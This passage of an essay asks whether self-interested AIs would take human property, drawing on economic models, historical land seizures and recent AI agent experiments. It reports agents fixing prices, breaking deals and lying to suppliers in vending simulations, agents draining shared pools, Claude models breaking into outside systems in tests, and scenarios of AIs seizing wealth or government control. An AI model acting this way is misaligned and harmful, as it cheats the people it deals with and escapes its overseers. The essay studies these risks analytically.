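A self-interested AI could meet most of these conditions better than a human family. It might never die, it has no heirs to squander its fortune, and Trammell and Patel say that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. But they treat AIs as capital that humans own and pass down, so their essay is about which humans end up with everything.

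Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions but rejects the assumptions. He finds it odd that they expect charitable trusts to own a growing share of wealth but don't consider that AIs might. If the law lets AIs own property, he expects them to end up with all the capital, even if everyone respects what humans own. If it doesn't, he thinks AIs will find it hard to do business. He also doubts that people could keep making sensible investments when AIs understood the economy far better than they did, or that anyone would honour property claims of unlimited size for ever.

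The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in a comment below Trammell and Patel's essay, likewise expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would know sooner than people which were worth owning. People can't protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because much of it isn't for sale to the public. There is already some sign of this in the growth of private firms, which held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, according to Trammell and Patel. Most small investors can't buy shares in these firms.

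Human investors would have AI advisers too, and Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good advice eventually. That assumes the advisers work for their clients. After 70 years, an AI adviser that took 1 per cent of a portfolio every year as its fee would leave the client with half as much as a free adviser would. The client might never notice, since the portfolio would still be growing.

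However, humans could slow the process a great deal by spending less. At a 10 per cent return, people who spent only 1 per cent of their wealth each year would still own half of everything after 500 years. Somebody with $100 million could live well on that, but somebody with $100,000 would have only $1,000 a year, so the humans who kept up with the AIs would mostly be those who were already rich.

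The effect on theft changes over time. As AIs grow richer, they have more to lose in a failed seizure, which is the small-share argument again. But every year that humans keep their property, they spend income that an AI would have reinvested. The original 99 units grow to 784 in 70 years if humans keep them, compared with about 78,000 if AIs had owned them.

An AI that wanted to end up with as much wealth as possible would prefer to take human property early, if it could. Lawful saving makes seizure less tempting only if AIs become rich before they become strong enough to take human property by force, and if returns on their savings were very high, both could happen within a few years.

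### Who gains when AIs bid for land

AIs with money to spend would compete for land, energy and minerals. In the wheat island example, a growing AI workforce raised rents several thousandfold, which made the islanders rich because they owned the land equally. The same rise could ruin people who own no land.

Let *ρ* again be the yearly rent of a hectare, and *h* the number of hectares that feed one person. Someone who owns *m* hectares and has *y* in other income is left, after paying for the land that grows their food, with

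*y* + *ρ*(*m* − *h*).

Anyone who owns more than *h* gains when the rent rises, but anyone who owns less runs out of money when it reaches *y* ÷ (*h* − *m*). The table shows three people who each have $8,000 a year in other income and need a fifth of a hectare, which is about the world's present cropland per person.

| Rent per hectare | Owns no land | Owns a fifth of a hectare | Owns one hectare |
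|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $7,900 | $8,000 | $8,400 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| $50,000 | −$2,000 | $8,000 | $48,000 |

Rents that high are possible. A hectare of solar farm that averages 10 watts per square metre produces about 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $53,000 at 6 cents each. Panels and cables now cost too much to leave the landowner anything close to that. If robots made panels almost free and AIs would still pay 6 cents for electricity, most of the money would go to rent. People without land would then depend on new ways of making food. If a factory could feed someone with the solar electricity from 120 square metres, the land would cost that person $600 a year even at the highest rent in the table.

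Many people who do own property have much of their wealth in a home, which Trammell and Patel point out is almost useless to an automated economy. The poorest half of Americans, for example, have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Buyers of a house pay mostly for the building or for being near other people. The median American house costs $411,000, and a solar developer who probably wouldn't want it might one day want the more than 400 acres of Montana pasture that the same money could buy.

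It is unclear how soon this would matter. Natural resources other than urban land account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs that this share is rising. They expect the share to approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time before then.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, think the limits could be much closer because AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year. Use would then increase ten-thousandfold in about 66 years, compared with about 310 years at the slower rate. At 15 per cent, use doubles every five years, so even large errors in estimates of the world's coal or uranium make little difference to the result. The assumption that growth would continue at that rate is weaker, because shortages of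 land, materials or places to release waste heat would probably slow it long before all the energy was in use.

### Two economies on one planet

Growiec and colleagues describe how humans and AIs might come to compete as separate owners. At first, human-owned companies collect the income from AI services. To win customers and raise profits, managers then let AIs decide how to use a growing share of that income, or AIs take control of it by force. An AI might hold the money as a legal person, through humans who act as its front, or illegally.

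As long as the AIs respect human ownership of machines, both humans and AIs keep accumulating capital. The AI economy grows quickly and needs humans less and less, while the human economy grows slowly, so the AIs' share of all capital approaches 100 per cent. Inequality among humans might fall during this period, because gains that would have gone to the richest humans go to AIs instead. In Growiec and colleagues' equations, income that an AI keeps affects a country's people in the same way as income that goes to foreign shareholders.

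The two economies could exist side by side as long as there was enough land and energy for both. Growiec and colleagues say in a footnote that an AI economy entirely in space would avoid conflict over these. On Earth, a hectare can't be both a wheat field and a conventional solar farm, so humans and AIs would have to bid against each other for land, and the AIs would have far more money.

Rising rents would make land more expensive to buy, and so make seizure more attractive, as they did on the wheat farm. High prices would also persuade many owners to sell, which would leave less to steal. But a family that sold its farm for twenty years' rent, and then saw rents rise tenfold, could buy back only a tenth of it. If it had put the money into shares, it would also have traded land it could live on for a financial claim that others might stop honouring.

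Governments could protect people from rising rents by taxing land and giving everyone a share of the revenue. Land can't be moved abroad to avoid the tax. Trammell and Patel note that such a tax can't raise more than the income from natural resources, which at 5 per cent of all income wouldn't replace many wages. The revenue would at least grow as rents rose.

Another proposal is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. The same rule would stop people from selling their shares to AIs. Both policies need a government that can collect from the richest owners, including AIs, and that still wants to spend the money on people.

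### Governments that no longer need property owners

A strong government might prefer to keep what it collected. Ricardo worried about what machines would do to workers, but the owners in his examples stayed rich. In his June 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti argues that the owners would be the next to lose out. He is answering people who hope to secure their future by buying property or shares in AI companies before their jobs disappear.

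He imagines society in 2036 or earlier as a pyramid. AIs and robots at the bottom do all the work, and the state at the top enforces property rights. Between them is a thin layer of people who own the companies. Unlike old aristocracies, which supplied officers for the army, these owners don't fight, govern or produce anything. They have only financial claims, which they depend on the state to enforce.

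In a serious war, the state would want the factories and aircraft that humans own. The owners would complain and sue, and the state would arrest them and take their companies. The transfer itself would only change the names in a government database. The next morning, the AI running a missile factory would have generals and politicians on its board and would keep making missiles.

Countries that respect property tend to become richer than countries that don't. Borretti says this is because people work and invest less when they expect the state to take the results. The engineers on a seized oilfield could also leave. AIs that do what their legal owner tells them would work just as hard for the state, he argues, like bees that go back to work after the beekeeper takes their honey. A ruler whose workers were all obedient AIs would therefore lose very little by taking everything.

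Investors could still move their money before the state acted. According to Trammell and Patel, if one of two equally rich countries raised its taxes and investors put all their new money into the other, the second country would have twice as much capital as the first after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or after one year at a 100 per cent return. A government with a reputation for seizing companies could therefore fall behind its rivals quickly. But that risk also gives it a reason to seize companies without warning and use its own AIs to reinvest the profits at home.

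Borretti thinks the main disagreement is over whether the rich already control the state. He believes they have much less political power than people suppose, though he doesn't expect one essay to convince anyone. A recent case in Russia fits his view. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) reports that the authorities took assets linked to Vadim Moshkovich, the founder of the farming company Rusagro, who had been in detention since March 2025. He was 51st on a list of Russia's richest businessmen. The case shows that great wealth does little to protect its owner from a government that courts can't restrain. It isn't evidence that automation would make such seizures more common, because Rusagro still needs human workers.

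In a democracy, the owners might be vulnerable because there are few of them. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of households' publicly traded shares, and the next 9 per cent own another 39 per cent. A government could take nearly all of these shares from a tenth of the population, and most voters would gain if it gave the income to everyone. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would in some ways become easier after full automation, because high incomes would no longer be needed to reward hard work and people regard inherited wealth as less fair than wages.

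American politicians were discussing something far milder in 2026. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a plan in which AI companies would voluntarily donate shares to a public fund that could pay citizens. Some people in the industry expected the donation to be between 1 and 5 per cent. A stake of that size would give the public some income but no control over the companies.

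### From human governments to AI governments

If a state seized property, control of it would pass from some humans to others. For humans as a whole to lose it, AIs would also have to take control from the officials. Borretti expects competition between states to bring this about. Human officials sleep, know less than their AIs and take longer to decide, so a state that waited for its leaders to wake up would lose to one that let an AI order the counter-attack. Leaders would keep their titles, but they would choose from options written by AIs that could predict every choice.

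Some of this conflicts with the first half of his argument, in which owners lose their companies because AIs obey whoever legally controls them. If AIs remained that obedient, even slow or poorly informed officials could order them to protect human property. Borretti answers that people who could not resist their AIs would have lost their independence even if the AIs served them perfectly. That may be so, but dependent people can still own property. They would lose it at this stage only if officials chose to take it or the AIs stopped obeying.

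Kulveit disagrees with Trammell and Patel about whether ordinary people could prevent this. Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. If technology lets more people cause great damage, for example with engineered viruses, governments might have to give them a say even when their work is worthless. Kulveit replies that viruses kill people but do little to a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, a self-interested state would have a strong reason to reduce the number of people who could make it.

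He adds that people have controlled governments because they do the government's thinking, enforce its orders as soldiers and police, and can revolt or vote. He expects AI to weaken all of these at about the same time as wages fall. Elections are the most likely exception, since a law can keep giving people votes whatever their work is worth. But by then an AI would probably be enforcing the results.

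Property held by one government would be harder for a self-interested AI to seize openly than property held by millions of people, because the government would have an army. But an AI that already ran the ministries, the land registry and much of the army might gain control of everything at once without a fight. It would also inherit a rule that owners who contribute nothing may lose their property. Assadi hopes that AIs would reject such a rule because they expect to become obsolete themselves, but AIs that owned nothing would have no property to lose under it.

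## What past seizures of land and property show

Assadi's hope and Borretti's fear are both predictions about how the powerful treat owners they no longer need, and history offers a partial test of them. The best-studied case is North America, where Europeans and their descendants gained title to almost all the land, mostly by treaty, within two centuries of the first settlements.

### Raid or trade

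In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney start from much the same idea as Fearon, that both sides should prefer a deal to a damaging fight. Fights become more common when one side expects to lose less by fighting, for example because it has acquired better weapons, or when bargaining gets harder. The American Conservative notes that bargaining is easier when a tribe has clear rights to its land that other tribes recognise.

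At first, tribes often gave up their claims when settlers arrived, and when they didn't, the two sides usually negotiated, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that in each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles with them. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War, and in 1871 Congress voted to stop ratifying treaties.

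The early wars with Native Americans had badly hurt the colonists. The law professor Kades recounts in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that in King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, the tribes of New England destroyed or damaged more than half of Plymouth Colony's towns, and one in twelve of the colony's men died. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could win only land, which "can be had by purchase at less expense".

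Anderson and McChesney think the balance shifted from buying land toward taking it largely because of the standing army that the United States built up during the Mexican War of the 1840s and enlarged in the Civil War. Until then, settlers who wanted to take land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Consortium News quotes a passage saying that a standing army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". It also lets settlers pass the cost of a war to others. Suppose a tribe will sell its land for $40, and taking it by force costs $60. Settlers who must pay for the war themselves will buy the land. If taxpayers elsewhere cover nine-tenths of the cost, the war costs the settlers only $6, so they ask for troops.

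Anderson estimated in a 1995 book that the Mexican War led to almost 11 more battles a year and the Civil War to about 25 more (Birzer, *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, 2017). These estimates can't isolate the effect of the army, because settlers were reaching the Great Plains at about the same time. Some western tribes were nomadic and had no leader who could hold every warrior to a deal, which made bargaining harder whatever the army's size. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) criticizes a popular version of the argument, in which the West was peaceful until the federal government arrived.

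Even so, an AI might seize land when the fight cost more than the land was worth, if it could use a government's army or make other AIs share the cost.

### Sales under pressure

Kades agrees that the United States took little land by direct force, but he calls raid or trade a false choice. American negotiators used bluffs, bribes, fraud and threats to lower prices, and the government seldom had to fight. He thinks the colonisers would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had been cheaper.

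One of the cheapest ways to acquire land was to prevent buyers from competing for it. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from Native Americans, so settlers could not bid against each other. AIs could do the same without stealing anything. If many AIs wanted the wheat farm, they would bid its price up to 16,000 tonnes. If they agreed that only one would make an offer, an owner who could still farm with human workers might have to accept little more than 5,000 tonnes, the farm's value before the machines came.

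Settlers also made land cheaper by spreading disease and by killing or driving away the animals that tribes hunted. Hunters had less reason to refuse an offer for land that no longer fed them. Kades gives disease and the loss of game a much larger role than battles.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model such pressure in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. Settlers choose how much violence to use before any negotiation, and the Indigenous group decides how hard to resist. The settlers then make an offer, which the group either accepts or rejects by going to war.

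Violence can benefit settlers even when both sides expect a deal, because it can lower the price the owners will accept. In a simplified example, land is worth 100 to its owners, who have a 40 per cent chance of keeping it in a war that would cost them 10. They will refuse any offer below 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. If raids and lost game cut the land's value to its owners to 60 and their chance of winning to 30 per cent, they will accept 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8. The settlers then pay 22 less for the land, so they gain if the violence costs them less than 22.

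In the full model, settlers use less violence when it is more burdensome for them, and more when resistance is more burdensome for the owners. Activists who ease the burden of resistance therefore reduce the violence and raise the price of the land. The model is theoretical, but Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a similar idea on actual treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land. A small number of battles is therefore poor evidence that the owners sold freely or got a fair price.

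People divided property more evenly where they were about equally strong. Kades cites a study of the California gold rush, when thousands of armed miners worked where officials had no control. They rarely fought, and their rules gave each miner a claim of roughly equal value. AIs of similar strength might respect each other's property for the same reason, but humans would get an equal share only if they were about as dangerous as the AIs.

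Kades also suggests that relations depended on what each side produced. The French came mainly for furs and relied on Native American trappers, so they had more peaceful relations than the British, whose farms replaced the forests that the tribes hunted in. But the Acadians, French settlers in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, farmed and still lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century with exceptionally little violence. They farmed mostly salt marshes that they had drained themselves, which took little land from their neighbours. AIs might similarly get on with humans as long as they kept to deserts and the sea floor.

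### Cherokee removal

Assadi thinks the United States would have gained more if it had taken less land from Native American tribes. Writing as guive, he argues that it should have kept to Thomas Jefferson's policy of persuading tribes to give up hunting for modern farming and then acquiring the land they no longer needed. On the AXRP podcast, he calls this a "semi-coerced sale" that might have left the tribes about a tenth of their land.

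President Andrew Jackson dropped the policy in the 1830s. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Tribes farther west then had good reason to distrust American offers, and he thinks this distrust made later wars worse.

*Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart, 1995) found that most Cherokee households were already producing more food than they needed before they were removed from their land. The Cherokees also had a newspaper, mills, roads and a constitution modelled on the American one.

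According to *Cherokee Removal*, the Cherokees' success made white settlers and politicians more determined to remove them, because prosperous farmers would stay for good. The discovery of gold on Cherokee land in 1829 added to the pressure. The Cherokees had adopted much of the settlers' way of life, but they had no vote in the government that decided whether to uphold their rights. This weakens Assadi's hope that AIs would spare humans who belonged to the same property system.

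Under an 1835 treaty, the Cherokees received $5 million for 7,882,240 acres, according to a blog post by profleroy (2018). That is about 63 cents an acre, or about half the government's minimum price of $1.25 for public land. The National Endowment for the Humanities notes that the Cherokee Nation clearly did not support the treaty. The Senate ratified it by 31 votes to 15, and one changed vote would have defeated it.

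In May 1838 the army began rounding up 19,000 Cherokees. By the Endowment's figures, 4,000 to 5,000 died in detention camps, on the journey or soon afterwards. In *The Price of Cherokee Removal*, Gregg and Wishart (2012) put the deaths well below 4,000 and estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44 per cent of the total cost of removal. Relative to annual income, removal cost the Cherokees more than any major war has cost Americans.

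The government expelled about 80,000 Native Americans in all, according to *Unworthy Republic*, a Publishers Weekly review of historian Claudio Saunt's book. *'Unworthy Republic' Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s* reports that the government budgeted $500,000 but spent about $75 million. A reader's review on the shopping site Desertcart, a much weaker source, says the government sold the land for about $80 million. On these figures, it made a profit of about 7 per cent, while plantation owners and financiers did far better.

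Assadi may therefore be right that removal left the country worse off, but many of the people who wanted it profited. His claim about lost trust is harder to check. Battles did begin to outnumber treaties soon afterwards, but the larger army and the move onto the Plains could also explain that.

### Conquerors who needed people and conquerors who didn't

The table compares Cherokee removal with four other cases.

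| Case | Did the takers want the victims' labour? | Did the two sides share a legal system? | Gap in power | Did the takers gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee removal | Hardly | Partly, through treaties and courts | Large | Planters and financiers did, the government barely |
| Tasmania | Hardly | No | Extreme | Yes, they got almost the whole island |
| British India | Yes, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Increasingly | Large, but with few Britons present | Yes, mainly through taxes and trade |
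| English enclosures | Yes, for wages | Yes | Large, because landowners dominated Parliament | Yes, through higher rents |
| War Communism | Yes | Yes, until the new rulers rewrote the law | Large, but contested in a civil war | They kept power, but output collapsed |

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational. In his account, about 10,000 years of isolation had left a small population with very simple technology and no authorities who could negotiate. After British settlers arrived around 1800, the two sides killed each other in scattered attacks until few Tasmanians remained. The colony moved the survivors to an island, where most died.

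Some of this account is too simple. Negotiation was possible, at least towards the end. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. Many people of Aboriginal Tasmanian descent also live on the island today, though Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct".

Settlers in Australia wanted grassland for sheep, and Britain sent them convicts to do the work. They could therefore use the land without the labor of the people who already lived there, much as an AI could if it brought its own workers.

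The British in India had no such replacement workforce. They needed Indians to grow crops, pay land taxes, fill the army and staff the government. Assadi points out that some royal families kept their lands throughout British rule. Princes still governed about two-fifths of the country's area when British rule ended in 1947. Independent India took Hyderabad from its ruling family in 1948. The princes had helped a small number of foreigners govern, but the new government needed them less.

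Assadi gives a similar reason for the survival of the Aztec royal family, whose members became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to run. He also tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn their fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead, which is how Olson's stationary bandit would reason. The advice was good because the land yielded more when Chinese farmers worked it than it would have as pasture.

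The English enclosures show that owners can lose land to people who share their law, language and religion. Enclosure turned open fields and commons, where villagers grazed animals and gathered fuel, into private farms. Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, covering about 6.8 million acres, or a fifth of England. People with recognised rights usually received a plot in exchange, but many poor villagers who had used the commons only by custom got little or nothing.

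Landowners usually collected higher rents after enclosure. They dominated Parliament, so they could enclose land legally, and their own estates remained secure. This counts against Assadi's argument that robbing one group puts everyone else's property at risk, although the villagers could still work for wages.

Assadi's main evidence for that argument is War Communism, the Soviet policy of 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned grain and suppressed private trade. On AXRP, he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. But Russia was also fighting a civil war after more than three years of world war, so the seizures can't have caused all of the decline.

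In the same example, peasants lost the grain they had grown, so they had less reason to sow, while landlords lost their estates, mostly to peasants who went on farming them. In 1921 the government replaced requisitioning with a tax and allowed private trade again. By about 1926 farm output was close to its pre-war level, though the landlords never got their land back.

War Communism is therefore good evidence that robbing people who work reduces output, as it did on nationalised oilfields. But it offers little evidence that output also falls when the people robbed only collect rent, as the landlords did and as human owners would in a fully automated economy.

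### Why rulers sometimes seized people instead of land

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explains why some rulers wanted control of people more than land. If good land is free, a worker can earn as much on his own farm as on someone else's. To hire him, a landowner has to pay him nearly everything he produces, which leaves no rent. Free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work therefore can't all coexist. A government that wants to support a landowning class has to stop the peasants from leaving.

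Russia is Domar's main case. In one sixteenth-century war it had more than 300,000 men under arms, and it gave land as payment to many of those who served it. But peasants were moving to newly conquered territory along the Volga, and land was worth little without peasants to work it. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs. Even in the early nineteenth century, Russian novels described a landowner's wealth by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned the size of his estate.

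Suppose a free worker produces 30 units and demands 28, while a serf produces 20 and costs 10 to keep. The landowner gets 2 from the free worker and 10 from the serf. If the population then grows until land is scarce, a free worker might produce 20 and accept 12, while a serf produces 13 and still costs 10. Now the landowner gets 8 from the free worker and 3 from the serf, so he gains more by freeing his serfs and keeping the land.

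This fits the American South, where fertile land was plentiful, workers were scarce, and planters enslaved people. It also fits western Europe, where serfdom was declining by 1300 as the population grew. It doesn't fit England after the Black Death of 1348, when workers became scarce again but serfdom didn't return. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) describes the opposite view, that scarcity freed peasants because they could move to vacant farms or find work in towns.

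Domar accepted that his theory couldn't explain the English case, and that politics decides whether landowners can stop workers from leaving. Klein and Ogilvie later tested the theory on Bohemia and found that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom, though politics and other factors could also matter.

Cheap AI labour would make workers plentiful and land scarce, as extreme population growth does. On Domar's reasoning, a self-interested AI would then want land and gain nothing by owning people. That would make enslavement unlikely, but people still wouldn't be safe, because the AI wouldn't need them to work the land. A landowner who freed his serfs still needed them as tenants or hired hands, so they could stay on the land.

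Sheep farming is the closest thing to automation in Domar's account, because it takes a lot of land and few workers. In sixteenth-century England, landowners replaced crops and villagers with sheep, and Thomas More complained that sheep were devouring men. But the landowners still needed shepherds to tend the flocks, weavers to make the cloth and customers to buy it. Even the settlers in Tasmania relied on convict labor.

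Humans carried out all of these seizures. Hatred led some of them to take more than they could profitably use, and conscience led others to take less, so their choices are an uncertain guide to what an AI with neither motive would do.

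## Whether AI systems would be self-interested

The argument about seizure applies only to self-interested AIs. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour such AIs, so they could arise without anyone building them on purpose.

### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AIs seem to meet all three. Companies run many different systems, build new ones by copying or imitating old ones, and drop those that sell badly. AIs could also evolve far faster than animals, because a new generation doesn't take years to grow up.

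Hendrycks next argues that competition would spread undesirable traits among AIs. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and more, so it will often earn more, and other companies will copy it. AIs that are hard to switch off, or that only seem useful, would spread for similar reasons. Hendrycks doubts that people would prevent this. He expects companies and armies that fear falling behind rivals to spend less on safety, and to stop checking their AIs' decisions after a few years without trouble.

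He also thinks that the usual evolutionary reasons for kindness wouldn't protect people. Animals help relatives and others who can return the favour. Humans aren't related to AIs, and would have little to offer them once AIs were far more capable.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do, to describe anything that spreads at the expense of others. By this definition, an AI that puts a farmhand out of work is often selfish, even if it does exactly what the farmer asks and has no goals of its own. The argument about seizure also requires competition to favour AIs that want things for themselves.

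One reply is that people do most of the selecting. Developers choose which systems to train further, customers choose which to pay for, and neither group wants an AI that will steal from them. Breeders turned wolves into dogs in much the same way. If AIs earned wages, as Assadi proposes, developers would have another reason to favour AIs that wanted to repay them.

Suppose 1 per cent of AIs bend the rules, and each round of copying increases their number by 10 per cent relative to honest AIs. They would make up half of all AIs after about 48 rounds. If people also find and withdraw a fraction *q* of the rule-benders in each round, these spread only when

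1.1 × (1 − *q*) > 1.

Withdrawing a little over 9 per cent of them each round is therefore enough to stop them. The reply works well if the AI cheats its own customers, who have good reason to look for cheating, but badly if it cheats strangers, because its customers then share the profits.

### Seizing property for somebody else

An AI that served its owner perfectly could still seize other people's property for that owner. In *AGI and War*, a country uses AIs to conquer its neighbour, and in Borretti's essay, a government takes over companies whose AIs obey whoever legally controls them. The comparison between seizing and buying stays much the same, except that the owner, rather than the AI, gains or loses.

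An AI could also seize property to pursue a goal somebody gave it, since resources help with most goals. Such an AI might show less restraint than a self-interested one. In Thompson's model of the stationary bandit, an AI taxes people instead of stealing everything at once only if it is patient enough. If its owner tells it to finish this year with as much wealth as possible, it gives no weight to later years. Its discount factor is therefore zero, and it steals everything, even if this leaves its owner poorer in the long run. An AI that wanted wealth for itself and expected to be around next year might leave people their tools and seed and tax them instead.

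### AI agents that run a business

Tests in which AIs run vending businesses provide some of the best evidence about how they treat other people's money. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had AI models run a simulated vending business, which they often did badly. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't work out how to stock the machine, announced that the business had closed, and then complained by email about fees charged after the closure.

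Later models are much better at business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, finds its own suppliers and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location.

In July 2026, Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, reported on an Arena contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email each other under human names. Сизов (2026) recounts in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol suggested that none of them sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. The management answered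 every complaint that it might or might not act, and it never did.

Opus soon became the worst offender, breaking 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Salib and Goldstein's buyer and seller behave the same way when no court will enforce their bargain. Competition also seems to increase misconduct, since *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports more of it in the Arena than when models ran a machine alone.

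The rate of cheating has varied a great deal between versions of the same company's models:

- Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies, a kind of power-seeking that the earlier Opus 4.8 had largely given up.
- Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.
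- Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

The figures for the two Opus models are from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which found that Opus 5.5 still lied. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

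These results partly support both sides of the argument about selection. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 when it ran a machine alone and Opus 5 averaged $11,182, so a customer who cared only about profit might have preferred Opus 5, which formed cartels. But GPT-6 Astra made the most, $15,515, and never lied. An honest AI can therefore win this kind of competition, at least while good business decisions matter more than cheating.

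Losing money may also change what an AI is willing to do. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. In the simulation, pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and the tools available to a struggling agent were often harmful.

None of these agents kept the profits. They had instructions to make money, so their lies could come from self-interest or from doing the job too zealously, and a supplier would lose the same amount in either case.

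### Agents that share a common resource

In GovSim, a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues, groups of AI agents had to limit their fishing, grazing or pollution so that a shared resource could recover. Most groups used it up. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews later work, which found that better reasoning didn't reliably make agents more cooperative.

GovSim gave every agent the same power, but Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what happens when one agent can take everything. Four agents, all running on the same model, share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the game ends if they leave less than $12. Each agent's payoff in a round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left.

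In the equal version, no agent may take more than $30 a round. In another version, three agents choose first, and a "king" may then take everything that is left. The table shows averages over five games for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Rounds survived, equal agents | Rounds survived, with a king | Share of the remaining pool that the king took each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 30% |
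| o3 | 12 | 7.2 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 3.8 | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 2 | 40% |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 1.2 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 1 | 96% |

How much the powerful agent could take made the largest difference. Compared with the equal version, the share of games that lasted 12 rounds across all eleven models was 35 per cent lower when the powerful agent moved last but could take no more than $30, 73 per cent lower when it could take everything, and 87 per cent lower when it could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

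However, most of this taking was foolish as well as greedy. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each. If the king takes the remaining $75, it earns $25 and the game ends. If it takes only $15, it earns $20, and the $60 left in the pool grows back to $120. Over 12 rounds, the king would earn $240 this way. A self-interested king would therefore take only $15 each round until the last, and then take everything left.

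GPT-4o and o3 did roughly this in the games that Borah shows in detail, where their kings took little at first and a large share at the end. Such a king behaves like a patient stationary bandit, whose restraint ends when it has no future income to protect. GPT-4o-mini's king destroyed its own income almost at once. Models evidently don't always follow the best strategy even when they can identify it, since all six that Borah asked directly whether to take the maximum immediately or harvest sustainably chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time.

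The pool also differs from land because an agent that takes the whole pool destroys it. A king who seized a wheat farm could take the harvest every year, so even a patient king would have no reason to delay seizing it.

Agents were less willing to take from each other when they had to vote on it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, write rules for it as short computer programs, and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for catching too much or expel it from the group. In the hardest version, there are too few fish to support all five. The agents readily drafted rules to expel a member but almost never passed them, even when passing one would have saved the rest.

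The four agents' refusal to expel the fifth may depend more on training and instructions than on any calculation of what they stood to lose. They expressed ethical concerns throughout, and the researchers could steer how willing they were to sacrifice themselves or others. Purely self-interested agents might have expelled the fifth, though they could also have refused for fear of being expelled next, which is the fear that Assadi relies on.

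### Break-ins during security tests

AI systems have also intruded on property in the real world. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet.

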